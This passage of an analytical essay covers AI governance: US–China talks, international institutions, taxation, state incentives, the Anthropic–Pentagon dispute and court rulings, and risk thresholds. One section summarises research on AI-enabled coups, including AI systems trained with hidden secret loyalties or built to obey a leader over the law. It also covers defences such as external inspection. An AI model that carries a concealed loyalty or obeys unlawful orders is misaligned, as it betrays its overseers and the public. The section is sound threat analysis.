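Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. This was a change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China. Yet during the same trip he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

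These talks have produced a spoken understanding and a plan for a hotline, which is modest for three meetings between presidents in one year. But they show that governments hostile to international regulation will still discuss particular dangers that threaten them both. Neither government announced any results on jobs or the distribution of wealth.

### Could such bodies work?

Inspectors could find the data centres where the largest AI models are trained. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need a data centre with the electricity demand of a city of a million people. He is replying to critics of an "IAEA for AI", who say that software is intangible and inspectors cannot count it like uranium. But in the two-developer example, inspectors need to know how thoroughly each developer tests its models, which they cannot learn from the size of its data centre. They would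 have to see test results and perhaps use the model, and companies would worry about revealing their secrets. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

Enforcement against the two leading powers would be harder still. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Belfield's chips agreement could hardly punish the United States, which designs most of the best chips. It could offer China access to them, but Washington currently uses its chips to preserve its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened limits on China's access, including through rented data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.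 Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. Such an agency could protect its members from each other's haste, but China, the most important foreign rival, would remain outside.

Punishment matters less when both governments fear the harm enough, as in the table above. An agreement on pathogens or runaway agents may therefore hold even if nobody can enforce it. An agreement to slow the automation of office work probably wouldn't hold, because each government could increase its economic growth by breaking it.

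International bodies are also slow. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency began work. Belfield accepts that his institutions may take years or decades. A pair of governments can move faster, but the other 190 or so governments have no say, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing might protect both countries' developers at everyone else's expense. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) recommended first monitoring whether existing efforts could organise themselves well enough. That advice was reasonable at the time, but six years later there is still no body that could inspect frontier developers in both the United States and China.

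Ball concludes that the United States should concentrate on governing AI at home. He sees a tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty. He argues that a country with tested methods will be best placed to use any opportunity for international cooperation, and that private auditors can work across borders more easily than governments can. He is right that a government with no working rules has little to offer in a negotiation. But a government that counts the harm as 2 in the example will not act first unless it expects the other to follow, so national rules may also have to wait for international assurance. Private auditors could provide that assurance only if both governments believed them, and it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington trusting an auditor from the other's country.

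Most of these bodies would not take responsibility away from states. The IAEA inspects under agreements that governments sign, and governments must keep track of their own nuclear material. A certification body would judge whether a state regulates well, and members would enforce any trade ban through their own customs officers. Each of these designs gives states more to do, because they must regulate their developers, prove that they do so, and act against states that do not. The joint project is an exception, because it would move decisions about training and release to a common board. A Dutch voter who disliked one of the board's decisions could help vote out only one of the many member governments.

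### Which effects need international rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, observe that cooperation between states is costly and that not every AI issue requires it. They use four factors to decide which ones do:

- whether harm crosses borders;
- whether companies can escape a rule by moving to another country;
- whether some states lack the capacity to govern the issue themselves;
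- whether national rules have to be compatible.

They apply these factors to nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models, and find strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing the companies that provide computing power, for example. The same factors can help to sort long-term societal effects:

| Task | Main reason for or against an international rule | Best level |
|---|---|---|
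| Restraining a race between developers | A rival abroad can undo one state's rule | International rule, national enforcement |
| Taxing developers' profits | Companies can move their profits | International minimum, national tax |
| Taxing the use of AI by residents | The customers stay where they are | National |
| Measuring effects on employment | Figures are more useful if countries can compare them | National collection, common definitions |
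| Schooling, retraining and income support | One state can act whatever others do | National, with outside money for poor states |
| Keeping humans in control of civilian ministries | Each state can staff its own offices | National |
| Keeping humans in control of armed forces | Each side fears that the other will decide faster | International limits |

Taxation shows how an international rule can help states use a power they already have. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 25%. If another country offers 5%, the developer can save $20 million by moving its profits there. With an international minimum of 15%, it can save at most $10 million, so the first country is under less pressure to cut its own rate. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on such a minimum for large multinationals. If a subsidiary pays too little tax in one country,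 another country where the group operates can collect the difference. In January 2026, however, the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from this cross-border collection. The exemption would cover most of the leading frontier developers.

The gradual loss of human control poses a special problem in the armed forces. A ministry that lets an AI system make its pension decisions can reverse course whatever its neighbours do, but a general who insists on checking the system's recommendations may lose a battle to one who does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. The Shenzhen understanding covers this problem, but it does not yet define which military actions are "major" or how much a human has to do.

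A country can provide income support without an international agreement on rules, but a poor country may be unable to afford it. If the Philippines lost much of its call-centre work to AI, its tax revenue would fall while much of the profit went to companies abroad. An international fund could help pay for the support, but the Philippine government would still have to decide who receives the money and deliver it.

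## The case against trusting states

Most plans for international bodies would give national governments more responsibility, which helps only if governments use their powers well. Some critics expect governments to neglect harms that are distant or fall on foreigners. Others fear that AI will free officials from the people who now restrain them, or remove a government's reasons to look after its citizens. Still others distrust central control of AI, whoever holds it.

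### Short horizons and organised interests

A government gains few votes by preventing harm that would occur after the next election or outside its borders. Suppose a measure costs a country $10 billion now and prevents $3 billion of harm a year for 20 years, a third of it inside the country. Ignoring interest, the measure prevents $60 billion of harm, including $20 billion inside the country. But a government that considers only the benefit to its own voters over the next four years counts $4 billion and rejects the measure. The short horizon matters more than the border, since a government that considered only its own country but looked 20 years ahead would accept. Public debt and climate policy suggest that real governments often discount later or foreign harm in this way.

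Organised interests make things worse. A small group whose members each stand to lose a lot will usually lobby harder than a large one whose members each stand to gain a little. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the US Senate in May 2023, senators brought up royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Even laws meant for the long term can end up serving such groups. Environmental campaigners won a US law around 1970 that requires federal agencies to study the effects of their decisions, and opponents of wind and solar farms now use it to delay those projects.

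Rivalry might also lead states to restrict commercial AI while rushing to deploy military AI, just as they strictly controlled civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. This would slow many useful applications without slowing the most dangerous ones.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a government decides separately whether to regulate companies and whether to arm itself with AI. Companies also do much of the basic research on frontier AI, so rules that slow them would probably slow military AI too.

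Effects on work also differ from climate change because many of the people harmed are voters who know what they have lost. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called AI's effect on jobs his "biggest nightmare". Governments are more likely to favour people who already have jobs than to ignore work altogether. Professional associations lobby for lawyers, but not for graduates whom no law firm has hired. A government under this pressure might protect practising lawyers from AI and do nothing for people trying to enter the profession.

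### Giving future people a voice

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill want to change these incentives from inside government. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), they suggest creating government research bodies to study the long term and requiring lawmakers to publish a bill's expected effects on future generations. They also propose assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to speak for future people. Their most ambitious idea is a separate legislative chamber devoted to future generations.

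Several countries have tried milder versions:

- Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which in practice let him delay them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor.
- Hungary created a commissioner for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman about four years later.
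- Finland has had a parliamentary Committee for the Future since 1993. It mainly writes reports.
- Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise and review public bodies but cannot overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited its cost and its effect on the environment, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered.

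Four cases are too few to prove much, but the bodies that could obstruct a government did not last as well as those that mostly advise. This is a problem for the separate chamber, which would have more power to obstruct than any of them.

Another approach is to pass laws that take effect automatically, such as income support triggered by a fall in employment among people entering the workforce. Only the government that passes such a law has to be farsighted. A later government could repeal it, but would have to do so openly, while many voters were relying on the support.

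### When fewer people can refuse

In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got in anyway and voted the declaration down within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

A leader who wants to seize or abuse power has always needed many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this check by replacing a growing number of those people.

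Suppose an illegal order requires the cooperation of 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These figures are only illustrative, since real soldiers watch what others do and one refusal seldom stops a coup, but they show how much protection comes from the number of people involved.

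Davidson and colleagues describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could have military AI systems built to obey him personally rather than the law. Someone who helps to train a system could give it a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until the system was widely used. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

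The best reply is that people can also build machines that refuse, and an AI system that reliably rejects illegal orders might be a better check than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules requiring this, to have outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and to give more than one institution access to powerful models. A legislature with its own AI system could, for instance, search a ministry's records for signs of abuse.

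This reply assumes that a government would buy systems that can refuse its orders. It also leaves open who decides what counts as illegal, since an AI system in the middle of a military operation can't realistically wait for a court to rule.

### A state that needs its citizens less

A government can stop serving its people without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare future AI states to countries that live off oil. A state that depends on taxing labour has a selfish reason to keep its people educated and healthy, but one that can fund itself by selling oil has less reason to do so and can buy off or suppress those who complain.

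Suppose a dollar spent on schooling raises a pupil's later wages by $4 and the state taxes wages at 30%. The state gets $1.20 back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for schools. If AI reduces the gain to $2, the state gets back only 60 cents, and this ruler closes the schools. A government that cares about its citizens would keep them open at a loss.

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the point to all of society. Its central claim is that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI takes over these roles, people may keep the right to vote, but strikes and tax revolts lose their force. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which makes it harder for governments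 to correct the economy.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross's *The Oil Curse* (2012) found that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers. But many of them were autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

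Norway, the best-known counterexample, was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969. It puts the state's oil income into a fund, aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, and still taxes wages heavily. But Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely off oil, then gradually lost them after 1999. Strong institutions that predate the money seem to help, but they don't guarantee that democracy will last.

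Norway is only a partial test, however, because oil replaced some of the state's tax revenue but not Norwegians' work. If Norwegians all went on strike, hospitals, schools and most companies would close. AI might deprive citizens of the influence they have both as taxpayers and as workers, and no oil state has shown what happens then.

The argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI to support displaced workers. In the earlier tax example, wages supply 75% of the state's revenue before AI shifts income to capital, but only 50% after the state raises its tax on capital to keep its revenue at the same share of national income. The tax that pays for income support thus makes the state a little more like an oil state.

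Paying citizens directly, under a rule that no single government can easily change, would reduce this danger. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but its rule was too weak to protect the payment. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut because the money needed the legislature's approval each year.

### Spreading capability

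The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to central control in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and leave society badly prepared if a model spreads anyway. They would rather strengthen the defences around likely targets. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they trust email filters and browser warnings more than models that refuse to write the emails.

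OpenAI has adopted similar language. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) prefers a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" to one in which a few companies control superintelligence. He wants democratic processes, rather than AI laboratories alone, to settle the main decisions. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that governments should not hold too much power either.

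In a hypothetical case, one organisation has a powerful model and a 1% chance per year of misusing it badly. If 100 organisations had the model, each with the same independent chance, the yearly risk that at least one misused it would be about 63%. There would be 100 times as many misuses on average, so spreading the model would do less harm only if each misuse did less than a hundredth of the damage of a misuse by the sole owner.

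Spreading access to a model could plausibly reduce the risk that someone uses it to seize political power, because a sole owner might take over a country, while one of a hundred owners would face 99 others with the same tools. It is much less plausible that spreading access would reduce the danger from a pathogen, which can do as much damage whoever releases it. It hardly helps with effects on work, because a translator's clients get access along with her and may no longer need her.

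OpenAI is an awkward advocate of decentralisation. Most people use its best models through a service that the company can change or withdraw. A government can also cut off access, as happened to foreign users of two models in June 2026. Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development, which would require considerable central power. Altman accepts that OpenAI may at times have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

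Resilience also needs governments. They required or paid for most of Altman and Pachocki's own examples, such as seatbelts, traffic laws and roads. So this argument counts against a state owning or controlling the leading models, but not against it paying for defences and setting rules for everyone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense illustrates these worries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

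American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed more than the commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model and had no technical way to stop it.

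In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully obtain records of people's movements, purchases and posts, for example, but until recently it had no way to read all of them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. He offered to help it switch to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

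The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested that officers call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also feared that Anthropic might hide unwanted changes in a new version of the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates too much uncertainty for the military.

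This concern is reasonable, because an officer who plans an operation around a system has to know that it will work, and voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. But it is mainly a reason to choose another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many others.

He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, unless it gave in within three days. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

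Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Altman's question

OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon around the same time. Altman then called for debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* quotes the question and sides with democratic states on grounds of legitimacy. It finds the Pentagon's position defensible for now, but argues that as AI spreads through civilian life, governments will have to be more than customers and occasional regulators.

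Put in those terms, the question favours the government, but Hegseth spoke only for the executive. Congress had passed no law that dealt clearly with either of the two disputed uses. If it had expressly permitted them after a public debate, Anthropic could still have declined to sell, but it could not have said that the law had failed to keep up. A ban would have excluded them from "all lawful uses" and left the two sides little to argue about.

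The number of suppliers matters too. While several developers can do the job, one developer's refusal is a business decision that causes the military some delay and expense. If only one had a suitable model, its refusal would come close to the veto Hegseth described, and the case for compelling that developer would be stronger.

### Two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The results differ:

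| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon (2–1) |
| Main ground | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's control over Claude's design is a risk, whatever its motives |
| Effect | Blocks the order to federal agencies and the ban on all business with contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department |

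In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By the time she ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

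The appeals court applied a 2018 law with different wording. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

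Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better suited to AI. Every developer trains its models and supplies updates, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that openly insists on a limit.

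Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objected that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

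The litigation partly supports the view that courts can restrain a government. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, and she later made the officials' reasons public. But courts also defer to governments on security. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation before ruling on the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an armed conflict.

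Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once. It estimated that the measures, if reinstated, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller developer facing the same ultimatum might have accepted the clause, and the public might never have heard about it.

### A different governor, or more restraints on this one

These objections to states do not show that someone else should govern. Company executives can be as short-sighted as ministers, and they answer to even fewer of the people affected. A developer's chief executive is better placed than a minister to give an AI system a secret loyalty, because the company's own staff train it. Companies have also never depended on taxes from the general public, as states have. International bodies consist largely of the same governments that people hesitate to trust.

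*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) helps explain why weakening the state is risky. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" in which state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Officials with automated surveillance could overpower society, or private actors with powerful AI could make the state irrelevant. Taking powers away from the state guards against overpowering officials but makes it more likely that private actors will make the state irrelevant.

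Bullock and colleagues therefore favour a state that can act but remains under control, with technical safeguards, adaptable rules and institutions that keep people involved in decisions. For military AI, this could mean a statute that specifies the allowed uses, records that judges and legislators can inspect, and more than one supplier. A rule against punishing companies that openly decline a contract would also help, because a company could then refuse to take part while Congress still decided what the military may do.

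Legal restraints on a government's use of AI work only in countries where courts and legislatures can enforce them. A government that already ignores its judges will not obey a published rule on surveillance. A foreign developer's refusal to sell to such a government may be one of the few checks left, but it will matter less once a comparable model is free to download.

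## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Governments have long decided how much risk from aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations is acceptable. They often set a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a harm may be. No government appears to have set one for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model.

### How a risk threshold works

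A usable risk threshold specifies a harm, a probability, a period, and a rule for what happens above the limit. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, the harm is the death of a member of the public and the period is a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators call this keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

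In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gathered such limits from other industries to see what AI companies and their regulators could learn from them. The table shows some of these limits, along with a British limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more.

| Harm | Who set the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that stops an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | US Federal Aviation Administration | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
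| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant | UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 50 or more deaths in an industrial accident | UK Health and Safety Executive | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 deaths from the transport of dangerous substances | UK Health and Safety Commission | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 deaths from fixed installations and tunnels | Swiss Federal Office for the Environment | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year |

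The last two limits differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. They cover different activities, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Regulators arrived at their numbers in various ways. The American aviation regulator started with accident records. Airliners had had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulator wanted new designs to do no worse, so it set a limit of one such accident per ten million flight-hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a hundredth of that limit.

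The British nuclear limits came out of a public inquiry into a new power station, Sizewell B. The inquiry's chairman, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so the next year and invited comments. Most other regulators seem to have used a simpler process. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators had mostly reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many of them set the limit for an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year.

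So the public has rarely chosen these limits in any strong sense. But a public authority set each limit in the table, and a legislature can overrule it.

### Why large accidents get stricter limits

Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a million people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives one expected death a year. By that measure, the model would be less dangerous than bees and wasps, which kill about 60 Americans a year.

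The model would still be unacceptable under the limits that many safety regulators use. The British limit for an accident that kills 50 people works out at 0.01 expected deaths a year, a hundredth of the model's figure. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to 1 in 10 million for a hundred. Extended to a million deaths, the guideline would permit a chance of 1 in a million billion a year. Nobody could show that a model meets such a limit, so a regulator that copied the Dutch rule would in effect ban any model that might plausibly cause a million deaths.

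One reason for this strictness is that a very large disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. It can overwhelm hospitals, bring down a government or wreck the economy that would have paid for the recovery. People also learn a lot from small accidents, but they may not be able to use the lessons of a huge one.

Another reason for a strict limit is that it leaves room for error, since estimates of rare events are often wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the developer's figure.

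The objection to a stricter limit for large accidents is that it treats a death in a crowd as worse than a death alone. A society that follows it may spend money on preventing one enormous accident when the same money would have saved more lives on the roads. Whether that is right is a question of values, which technical experts in AI are no better placed to answer than anyone else.

AI's benefits might justify a looser limit. Maritime regulators once estimated how much benefit an industry should bring for each death it causes. They based the estimate on aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. Revenue could also overstate the benefits, since some of what a developer earns is money that employers used to pay in wages.

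### From a risk limit to a safeguard

Koessler and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet estimate AI's risks well enough to decide on a release by comparing one number with another. They mainly want to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

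To take an example with invented numbers, a regulator might decide that a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. Analysts estimate that 200 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that its help would raise each person's chance of success by one in a million. Without safeguards, the model adds 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, to the yearly chance of an attack, which is 20 times the limit. Safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts would bring the added risk down to the limit.

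The regulator can now require any model that helps novices this much to have safeguards that stop at least 95% of attempts. Testers can check both parts of this rule without re-estimating the chance of an attack for each model. But the rule depends on the analysts' figures being accurate. If 2,000 people would try rather than 200, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts.

No single organisation has all the information needed for such a calculation. A developer knows best what its model can do, while a government's intelligence agencies know more about how many people might attempt an attack.

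The main reason to start from a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself. A developer that sets only capability thresholds may, without noticing, accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Measuring both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Setting the limit before anyone has tested the model also helps, because a company that has already paid for training has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable.

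But the same incentive can distort the estimates. A company that cannot change the limit may lower its risk estimate instead, and there is too little data on past incidents to prove the new figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate groups assess different steps of an attack, with one estimating how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. Regulators could also make their own estimates, but this would take a lot of staff and expertise.

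Developers may also choose a convenient baseline. A company could argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already on the market. If each of 20 successive releases increased the total risk by 5%, each might look harmless, but together they would raise the risk to more than two and a half times its starting level.

Setting a risk threshold requires difficult judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly when they release a model. They encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. I think this division is sensible, as long as companies' experiments don't become the standard because regulators never set one.

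### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised safety policies that would include thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could choose to define its thresholds by risk, by capabilities or in some other way. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU announced that they too would identify thresholds for severe risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) reports that the governments meant to do this before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

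The French summit's statement contained no such thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, asks developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

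The companies did more, since most of those with a frontier safety policy have at least set capability thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a company decided alone. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview was good enough at assisting cyberattacks to pass an "early warning" threshold, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. Google deserves credit for its openness, but Newman and colleagues call it "chilling" that Google had also chosen the threshold, run the test and decided on the response.

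### What experts want

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of these, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. They gave these average ratings to five options for who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
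|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

These results count against self-regulation, but they do not show that experts want governments to stay out of the decision. The participants also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (+1.46) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (+1.54). Most of the invitations went to a network of experts who advise the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and people who regularly sit on panels may think well of panels. Someone must also appoint a panel's members and decide when they disagree.

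The experts were less sure whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market, and their average rating was zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more willing to set thresholds despite uncertainty, and want them to be "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety. For instance, they would treat a model as an intolerable risk once it is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning a biological or chemical attack. In their proposal, researchers and civil society assess how severe the effects on society are, regulators decide what severity is acceptable, and developers show that their models stay within that limit.

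They add that damage one country can tolerate may be catastrophic for another, because a rich country can rebuild infrastructure that a poor one cannot. This is awkward for any government that sets a limit on its own. If Washington decides how much pandemic risk an American model may create, it also decides for people in Manila.

### Proposals in Washington

One of several proposals from American politicians is the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The secretary could act quickly, but one secretary might consider a 1% chance of catastrophe sufficient while the next might wait for 50%.

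Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to decide the most important case, superintelligence. Their bill would permanently ban it, defining it partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Other advanced systems would need approval from a new federal department. With a ban, no one has to estimate the probability of harm, but someone must still decide when a system counts as superintelligence. AI already outperforms people at some mental tasks and not at others, so much would depend on how the department tested for "cognitive ability".

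Amodei already wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. In an essay on 30 November, he proposed that a public authority also be able to stop a developer from training such a model or using it internally, and to act against any model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This resembles the approach of Koessler and colleagues, with the state in charge of the capability thresholds. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

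Amodei would also require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks who would audit these assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He observes that Anthropic already has one document written to comply with Californian law and another that sets out its own policy. A legal duty to assess risk achieves little if a company can satisfy it with a document that does not affect its decisions.

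### What risks the public accepts

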